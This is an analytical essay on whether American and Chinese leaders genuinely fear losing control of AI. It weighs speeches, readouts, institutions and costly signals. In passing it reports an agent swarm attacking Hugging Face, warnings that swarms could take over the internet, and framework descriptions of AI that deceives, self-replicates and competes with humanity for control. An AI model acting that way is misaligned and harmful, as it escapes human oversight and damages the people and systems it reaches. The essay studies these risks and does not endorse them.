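# Do American and Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI? The evidence

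## What counts as fear of losing control of AI, and how it can be detected

On 24 September 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, told Donald Trump at the White House that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's own summary of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had posted online that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

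It is less clear than it first appears that Xi fears people could lose control of AI and Trump does not. Xi's sentence comes directly after a call to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which is a different danger. In the same Chinese summary, Trump agrees that AI "concerns the future of humanity", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

Observers explain leaders' talk of losing control of AI in three main ways. Some think both leaderships truly fear a catastrophe. Others think the talk is a diplomatic pose, useful for winning friends or holding back rivals. A third group thinks both Beijing and Washington are truly afraid, but of different things. Debates among these groups often go wrong early because people use "control" to mean several things and assume that speeches reveal what leaders really fear.

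### Loss of control and the dangers next to it

Loss of control means an AI system acts against what people intend and they cannot stop or correct it. It is catastrophic when the harm is on the scale of a society or of humanity. If a system misbehaves and an engineer switches it off, that is a malfunction. There is reason to worry about a system that nobody can switch off, even if it does what everyone wants, but the disaster has not happened yet.

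Many definitions are looser. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects a range of them. Scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety meant AI systems outside anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks". A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. Read literally, that wording covers a lot of ordinary buggy software, so a senator could vote for the bill without having a catastrophe in mind.

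Stix and colleagues sort the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction the obvious example. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, meaning AI programs that plan and act with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nothing reported about the attack suggests harm on a national scale, so it was probably a deviation. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.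 That would be at least bounded loss of control, and a leader who fears losing control of AI would have this sort of event in mind.

The danger people most often confuse with losing control of AI is misuse, in which the AI does what its user wants and the user wants something terrible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, treats malicious use as its own category, and puts loss of control under malfunctions and effects on jobs under systemic risks. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human oversight.

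The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It separates "catastrophic and existential risks" from crime, false information, failures of critical systems and slow social damage. But its definition of these risks includes loss of control, deception and self-replication alongside the spread of dangerous capabilities, which is largely a question of who gets hold of them. It ranks misuse, false information and critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and recommends "forward-looking assessment" for catastrophes because nobody understands well what would trigger them. An official could therefore sincerely endorse the whole document, including what it says about catastrophe, and still spend the year working on more immediate problems such as fraud.

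An accident differs from loss of control because people can still step in. If software misroutes power and blacks out a city, engineers can restore the old settings. Mass unemployment could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Losing a technological race means that a rival has the better AI, and the usual remedy is to go faster, whereas someone afraid of losing control would normally want to slow down, or at least to stop and test. When Trump posted in September that the only one happy about a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres was China, the danger he had in mind was falling behind. A government can fear both falling behind and losing control, and the two fears will then pull its policy in opposite directions.

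### What "control" can refer to

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans. An AI system that does exactly what a security ministry wants is under human control from the ministry's point of view, but the people it watches may disagree.

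Engineers use the word "control" narrowly. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda from a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, defines control as monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where needed. It treats alignment separately, as building a system so that its behaviour, goals and values are as intended. A poorly aligned system can still be under control if the monitoring is good enough. Fear of catastrophic loss of control is fear of losing control of an AI's behaviour in this sense.

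Governments also want control of technology and information, an older ambition that has little to do with whether machines obey people. The Chinese word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the term may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that refuses to discuss forbidden subjects is *kekong* in the political sense, while a chip made in China is *kekong* in the last sense, however the AI running on it behaves. The United States has a similar ambition, and its export controls on advanced chips govern who may have the technology.

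Another worry concerns the command of weapons. A commander may deliberately hand the decision to kill to a machine, even one that works perfectly. The 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands belongs in this category. Military use of the term "loss of control" is also inconsistent. Stix and colleagues found that in defence documents it can refer to an enemy seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to stolen information, or to mishaps in air combat.

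The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), covers more than one of these senses. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who shares a name with China's premier, wrote the entry on it in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li found no established definition of *shikong* for AI in Chinese writing, and proposed that it means either that the system fails to operate in line with human objectives or that humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. That is close to the definition above, but requires only one of the two conditions. The same entry also includes a form of misuse, the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might extract from an AI model. It takes this usage from the AI Safety Governance Framework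 2.0, a document from TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI. The Framework also describes an AI that leaps ahead in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. A Chinese official who says *shikong* could therefore mean either this or the spread of weapons knowledge.

Li also borrows from the law of armed conflict, where judges ask whether a state controls an armed group. Under one test, a state has control if it funds and equips the group and also organises or plans its military actions. A stricter test requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. If these tests were applied to AI, as Li suggests, a government might pass the looser one but routinely fail the stricter one, because AI agents are designed to work without an order for each act.

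The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, while elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use the administration's term. Its appearance in a White House text is therefore not evidence that anyone there is thinking about AI that surpasses humans.

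### Whose fear counts

A leader here is someone who can commit the government. In China that means Xi first, then the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and the State Council, the government's cabinet. The Politburo's highest-ranking members form a standing committee of seven. When one of them warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described the speaker as one of China's "top seven officials". In the United States, the leaders are the president, the cabinet and Congress, but the 535 voting members of Congress often disagree, so a bill with one sponsor is evidence only of that member's views.

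Everyone else is an adviser, including scientists on expert panels, think tanks, standards committees and company executives, however famous. Their fears matter because leaders may come to share them, but they are weak evidence that any leader does. The World Internet Conference report has contributors from Tsinghua, Huawei, Alibaba, a government research academy and the University of Cambridge, among many others, and it states that it represents no country's position. Advisers' views can be just as far from leaders' views in Washington. Over the weekend of 12 September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for a slower pace. Trump published his "hoax" post on the Monday after.

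Fear also needs a definition. A president might admit, if pressed, that there is a small chance of catastrophe and still not worry about it. A more useful standard is whether the leader takes the danger seriously enough to give something up because of it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, and so might make it whether or not they believe it. Xi's sentence at the White House is an example, because it committed China to nothing and hardly anyone would argue for AI outside human control. Trump's "hoax" post is also cheap talk. Stocks slipped that Monday at the prospect of a slower AI buildout, and a president who was privately worried but wanted to steady the markets could have posted the same words.

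A costly signal is an act that someone without the belief would be unlikely to pay for. Trump came near the idea in another post that day, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump meant it as a jibe at their business sense. It also works as a reason to believe them, because a warning against the speaker's own interest is worth more than one that serves it. (The reason weakens if the executives expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more.)

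Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain leader fears catastrophic loss of control, and the leader then gives a speech about keeping AI under human control. Suppose also that 90% of leaders with this fear would give such a speech, as would 70% of leaders without it, because it sounds responsible. These numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 100 such leaders, 27 of the 30 who are afraid would give the speech, and so would 49 of the 70 who are not. Since 27 of the 76 speakers are afraid, the speech raises the observer's estimate from 30% to about 36%.

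Suppose 40% of fearful leaders would do something expensive, such as holding back a profitable AI system for months of testing, and only 5% of other leaders would. Then 12 of the 30 fearful leaders act, along with 3.5 of the 70 others, so the chance that a leader who acts is afraid is 12 in 15.5, or about 77%. The act is far better evidence than the speech, even though most fearful leaders in this example never do it, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely fearful leaders are to do something than other leaders are. They are 8 times as likely to take the expensive step, but only about 1.3 times as likely to give the speech.

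| What the observer sees | Probability if the leader has the fear | Probability if not | Chance of the fear afterwards (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
| No speech | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| A costly act | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% |
| No costly act | 0.6 | 0.95 | 21% |
| A costly act that also serves another purpose | 0.4 | 0.3 | 36% |

When almost every leader gives speeches about losing control of AI, a leader's silence is more informative than another speech. The last row is the hardest to apply in practice. Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Chinese companies would lose users abroad, so the restriction looks like a costly signal. But Arcesati cannot tell whether the motive would be worry about AI behaving badly or worry about know-how leaking out of the country.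 An action is no better evidence of fear than a speech if leaders without the fear would take it fairly often for other reasons.

Repetition misleads people too, because governments repeat approved lines. Once a leader has made a speech, the next nine like it are likely whether or not there is any fear behind them, so they add almost nothing. An observer who treated all ten as independent evidence, each with the ratio of 1.3, would raise the estimate from 30% to 84%, higher than the costly act raises it. The same goes for ten denials. A later statement adds evidence when it contains something new, such as an unfamiliar term or a promise that others can check.

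Statements can also expose a leader to penalties later. Political scientists distinguish sacrifices that a leader makes immediately from penalties that apply only if the leader backs down. A vague remark about human control involves neither, while a public pledge with a date exposes the leader to later penalties. How much those penalties matter depends on whether anyone at home can embarrass the leader for breaking the pledge, and in China few people can.

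### How to read Chinese official texts

Beijing releases much less unscripted speech than Washington does, so outsiders depend on documents, whose weight depends on who issued them. Decisions of the party's Central Committee and five-year plans carry the most weight, closely followed by State Council documents, then ministry rules, then technical frameworks from bodies such as TC260. Scholars' white papers and glossaries are not binding. A passage about *shikong* (loss of control) in a TC260 framework shows that specialists thought the danger worth writing down and that their superiors let them. The same passage in a plan that provincial officials must carry out would be considerably stronger evidence that leaders fear it.

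Party writers also use set phrases, which officials below them copy, so yet another use of "safe, reliable and controllable" carries little information. Analysts therefore watch for changes, such as a new term, a dropped one, or an old one that appears earlier in the text. Arcesati emphasizes Xi's use of *shikong* at the World AI Conference, the first time he is known to have applied the word to AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, looks at where safety appears in leaders' remarks on AI. It used to come at the end or get a perfunctory mention in a catch-all sentence, but in the July speech Xi gave a prominent place to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), meaning dangers that arise in the AI system itself and dangers that arise from its use. Arcesati does not think it is clear that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern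 about alignment, and Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Outsiders often get only a summary of what leaders say. Before the July speech, Xi's richest remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, where China's top leaders hear a lecture and discuss it, and state media publish only a digest. A readout, which is a government's own account of a meeting, is also a summary, and translation can change the wording further. The foreign ministry's English version of Xi's White House remark is "AI must be kept under human control". Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), the state news agency's account of the same talks, says the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies. The first is a general principle and the second is closer to a joint task, so a reader with only one version could read too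 much into its wording. It is safer to rely on the Chinese text, or on words that reporters heard themselves. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi said in public that same day that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control.

A readout is also one side's version. After the two presidents met in May 2026, the White House announced that they had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements did not affirm it. Similarly, the line in which Trump agrees that AI concerns the future of humanity comes from the Chinese readout, and Stan noted that the White House had not published its own readout by the next morning. Hours before the talks, Trump himself had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly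 where it is". *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, prints fuller texts of some of Xi's internal speeches months after he gives them, and these can be worth checking against the first summary.

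## The case that both leaderships share a real fear

Some observers think that leaders who talk about keeping AI under human control mostly mean it. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the worry of many Western scientists about catastrophic risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superhuman AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with today's methods, is more confident. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, last updated in October 2026, presents Chinese statements as a demonstration that China wants to coordinate on the problem.

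Both works are about China. The case that American leaders share the fear rests mainly on the fact that a catastrophe would harm Americans too, and on the warnings that company heads and scientists have given the government.

### A danger that crosses borders

Neither an engineered virus nor an AI system that copied itself between computers would stop at a border, so even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to worry about the other country's laboratories. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a policy based on this concern. Washington and Beijing would each make their own AI safer because they thought their own security required it, whatever the other did, and would share methods for detecting dangerous abilities. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an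 adversary to have it. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations.

Self-interest may not be enough to make a frightened government slow down alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country's laboratories have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both countries, and that a government could halve the risk from its own laboratories by ordering thorough tests. Without tests, each country faces a risk of about 4%. If China alone orders tests, the risk falls to about 3%, but only Chinese companies lose months to the testing. A Chinese leader who values those months more than one percentage point of risk will not order the tests, and neither will an American leader who reasons the same way. If both ordered tests, the risk would fall to about 2% and neither country's companies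 would fall behind the other's. Two frightened governments can therefore keep racing, so a leader's failure to slow down alone is only weak evidence that the leader is unafraid.

Leaders can also share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe without sharing a fear of it, since a leader may think it too unlikely to worry about. Advocates have therefore tried to connect the danger to things leaders already want. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argued that an "AI deal" with China could define Trump's legacy as a peacemaker. They may have suspected that the danger alone would not persuade him.

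Chinese leaders may worry more about their own country's AI than about America's. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that China's internet controls already keep many foreign AI products from the public, so a dangerous system from a Chinese laboratory seems the more likely problem. That is still a reason to fear losing control of AI, but it doesn't depend on what the Americans do.

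### A party that wants to be obeyed

The Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate organisations that it cannot command, and people who believe in the shared fear expect it to feel the same way about machines. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as the two competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017. China's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, were about what people could see online. Regulators have since applied the same tools, such as compulsory registration and testing, to companion chatbots and have begun to apply them to AI agents, as Sheehan notes. A party with these habits is likely to dislike AI that ignores orders, whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

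The Chinese Communist Party is used to controlling people and information, and powerful AI could help it do both. Computer vision already supports its surveillance system. The party therefore has a reason to want stronger AI, as long as the AI obeys. Most politicians cannot judge for themselves whether it will, because that is a technical question. The party's preoccupation with control becomes a fear of losing control of AI only if someone persuades its leaders that AI might not obey.

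### The scientists and what they have said

Several of China's most eminent AI experts believe people could lose control of AI. Andrew Yao spent thirty years at top American universities before returning to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University. He is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Graduates of his elite undergraduate class have founded leading AI companies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he said that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

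Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies technology policy and advises the State Council. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Xue, Yao, Bengio and others warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and said the big technology companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke publicly about AI safety in 2023 and, like Yao, was a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio leads.

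Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the bluntest about extinction. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

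Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese AI, suggests that these experts often say what they think. Experts in China rarely contradict a settled party line, but they have considerable freedom where the party has not settled on a view, so what they choose to say there gives some indication of their beliefs. Some may still warn about AI because they want to look like members of a global class of visionaries. Others have money at stake. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, often warns about unsafe AI and is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection against it.

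What scientists have their laboratories work on is better evidence of their fears than what they say in speeches. Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory produces some of China's best research on dangerous AI abilities. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed laboratory, signed the same pause letter as Zeng, but the academy publishes little on safety.

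### How their views reach officials

Professors have more say over AI policy in China than in the United States. Sheehan explains that Chinese business leaders are less willing and less able to shape public debate, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them as they write policy.

Advisers can shape what Xi says about AI. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Two years later Xi launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative with almost the same words, and he was still using a version of them at the White House in September 2026. It is harder to tell whether he accepted the phrase because the risk alarmed him or because nobody could object to it.

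Politburo study sessions give experts a more direct route to the leadership. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, party officials pick an expert and work on the lecture with them for months, holding up to three dress rehearsals, until it fits the leader's priorities. Xue has lectured at three sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Only two sessions have been about AI. Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory in Shenzhen, spoke at the first in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist, spoke at the second in April 2025. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor notes that both have been vocal about AI's risks, and takes their selection as a sign that Xi favours worried experts over dismissive ones.

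The dates don't support that for Gao. The paper he co-wrote warning that self-improving AI would be catastrophic by default came out in 2021, three years after the lecture, so it cannot have influenced the choice to invite him. In 2024 he described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Zheng has given milder warnings, such as that technology is a double-edged sword and has caused disasters before. His work on vision and robots also fits China's industrial plans closely, which is a simpler explanation for his invitation.

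After the 2025 session, state media reported that Xi wanted systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. ChinaTalk links this to Yao and Xue, because documents from their circle had called for early warning of catastrophic AI two months before. But a major party policy document from July 2024 used the phrase "monitoring, early warning" about biological hazards, so the wording may come from China's ordinary vocabulary for disasters. If so, the leaders have put AI in the same category as epidemics and industrial accidents. They could do that because they fear a very large accident, without believing that they might permanently lose control of AI.

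Xi also sent Yao a letter of praise in 2024, which became public. The letter honoured Yao's scientific work, so Xi would have had reason to write it even if Yao had never mentioned extinction.

### CnAISDA

The worried scientists' most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Singer and colleagues studied through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted China to have one too. Several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes, and websites appeared for supposedly official Chinese ones.

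The winner was a coalition called CnAISDA, which brought together Tsinghua, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between them. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, presented it as China's equivalent of the other countries' institutes and said it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry supported it, but think it may have been China's economic planning commission.

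As of June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its telephone number and address belonged to Tsinghua. The British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to speak for China abroad and advise the government at home, and its website was only in English. It did not test AI models itself, although some member institutions did. In 2024 Sheehan had said that a Chinese safety institute would be a strong signal of official concern, and described testing advanced models as the core mission of such institutes. By that standard CnAISDA is a weak signal, since it takes very few resources and gives Beijing a place in international meetings.

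The English version of the association's founding document proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which makes it a weaker commitment. The association's English name also puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Still, the Chinese text includes the words "existential risks", and an organisation with official backing would have struggled to print them if the leadership had thought the idea ridiculous.

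Singer and colleagues believe that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the experts behind it are sincere. They expect any influence to come through its members, whose standing in China rose when it launched. ChinaTalk, however, called CnAISDA a talk shop.

### The American route

In the United States, company heads have the access to political leaders that professors have in China. In May 2023 the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House, and Biden dropped in. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee the same month, and Amodei, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to it in July. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, later wrote the bill that covers loss of control, so at least two members of Congress seem to have listened.

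Some warnings reach both governments at once, through the UN Security Council. In July 2023 Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the same Council meeting, as The New Daily (2023) reported. Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi briefed the Council in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi and Trump met at the White House, Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Bengio said no member could contain the threat alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also proposed licences for the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control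 risk* (2026).

The American and Chinese governments responded in the same meeting. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and promoted open models. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the company heads were right. The most direct warning yet from the people who build AI did not visibly move the American and Chinese representatives, whatever their leaders felt in private.

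American companies have also used their access to officials to spread a different fear, that of losing an AI race to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of this race back to 2017 and argues that it has crowded out useful policy. An official who met company executives over the years would have heard reasons to speed up as well as reasons to be careful.

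### Selected quotations and competing advisers

MIRI chose the thirteen entries in its memo because they are promising. Leaving aside CnAISDA and the individual scholars, eight entries quote governments, leaders or official bodies, and only three of those describe AI slipping out of human control. The other five concern nuclear weapons, reckless competition or the need for global rules. The memo omits the Chinese foreign ministry's dismissal of Amodei's essay on slowing AI down as "fearmongering", although MIRI updated the memo a month later, on 13 October 2026. A list of unpromising statements could include the party's old saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Fu Ying's defence of open models against Bengio's warnings about them.

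The omission weakens the case for a shared fear less than it seems to. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that the official reaction was overwhelmingly about Amodei's treatment of China. He had asked for tighter controls on chip exports and named the Chinese Communist Party as the rival to stay ahead of, and the party predictably responded to that part first. Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan would work. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community admitted to growing concern about the most advanced AI and an interest in slowing it.

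In November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's own view.

Some also suspect that Chinese scientists say these things to reassure foreigners. The Logogram essay gives good reason to doubt this, since most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The argument is weaker for CnAISDA, which launched in Paris and has an English website. The concern also extends beyond a few famous scientists, since the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between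 June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in a column that Jewish World Review carried.

Chinese leaders get advice from accelerationists as well as from worried scientists. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes a group of accelerationist advisers who present AI as a cure for the country's economic troubles. Leaders who need growth have good reason to prefer that message, so even sincere, eminent and well-connected scientists may fail to persuade them.

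Sheehan proposes using technical dialogue to find out more. American officials should not take it on trust when their Chinese counterparts say they treat a risk "very seriously", he argues, but a technical dialogue often reveals whether the other side has really thought about it. Chinese officials could learn about Washington equally well this way. Such a dialogue would show whether a government's specialists understand the danger, but a president who has never spoken to them might still ignore it.

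## The case that talk of AI danger serves other purposes

Sceptics point to what people who warn about AI stand to gain. By sounding careful about AI, China's government could win foreign customers, diplomatic influence and perhaps American chips. In the United States, sceptics mostly suspect the AI companies, which might want rules that keep smaller rivals out. Many Chinese commentators see American safety talk as a way to hold China back.

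### Trust as an export strategy

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and the party's political language, argues that China's leaders see AI primarily as a way to raise the country's global standing. China's first comprehensive AI plan, published by the State Council in 2017, listed stronger international status ahead of security and economic growth among the benefits. The next year Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race and would have a "lead goose effect", after the bird that the rest of the flock follows. In 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a line about keeping AI under human control, at a gathering of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad.

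Colville's most striking evidence concerns the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a September 2025 TC260 document that describes AI competing with humanity for control. Colville quotes an expert in the accompanying official commentary as saying that the framework serves to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepares for Chinese AI to expand abroad. The first version also had a diplomatic side, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily that describes the framework as closely tied to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

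The commentary shows that somebody close to the framework saw a commercial use for safety, but not that the framework was written for that reason. An expert who wants Chinese companies to follow guidance has reason to tell them that it will help their sales. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the same framework as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Some of the framework's contents also fit the sales motive badly. A foreign bank choosing a chatbot worries about leaked data and wrong answers, but probably not about the chatbot copying itself and competing with humanity. Yet the drafters have kept that theme, and in the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) they ask whether self-improving AI could develop beyond human foresight and control. If they included such passages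 for show, they must have had foreign scientists and diplomats in mind more than customers.

The timing of Chinese leaders' interest in safety gives the sceptics another argument. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu recalls that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of large general-purpose models as a distant, low priority while their own models lagged behind. Safety became more prominent in leaders' speeches as those models neared the frontier. Lu links the change partly to ambition, because a country that wants to lead has to show, especially in markets where Chinese companies hope to sell, that it shares the concerns of people like the 200 or more AI researchers and former heads of state who signed the Call for AI Red Lines in 2025.

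The timing of the change in speeches also fits a government that began to worry as its companies' models improved. A weak model can't do much damage even if it ignores its operators, so leaders would have little to fear until around the time the models became strong. It would be easier to tell the two explanations apart if caution started to lose China customers.

Colville thinks open-source AI is already such a case. Bengio and others have warned that anyone can download these models, including people who want to do harm. Chinese companies and industry associations know this, but a real fix would probably make the models harder to get, and open source has been part of China's development strategy since 2021. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, adds that Xi has another reason to hesitate, because the popularity of these tools is a rare chance to make other countries depend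 on Chinese technology. Colville wrote in late 2025 that a U-turn was impossible, which now looks too strong. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. However, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts of that month's World AI Conference, notes that laboratory heads said they had felt no pressure to close their models.

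### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's biggest diplomatic gain so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that it proposed in July 2025 and hosts in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", so safety is one aim among several. No major Western democracy signed, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives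 First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports, and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Schaefer calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to push developing countries towards Chinese technology. She says China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been particularly successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced by this one.

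Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that China's AI diplomacy has a larger aim. Chinese proposals stress national sovereignty and cooperation between states, and leave out rights such as freedom of expression. Governments that accept them would also accept Beijing's view of who should control AI within a country. Wang finds that China is often reluctant to endorse commitments made outside its preferred forums. In September 2024, for example, it refused to back a blueprint for military AI in Seoul that dozens of other countries supported. This reluctance isn't unique to China, since the United States also stayed out of a later declaration on military AI, in Spain in early 2026, that China didn't join.

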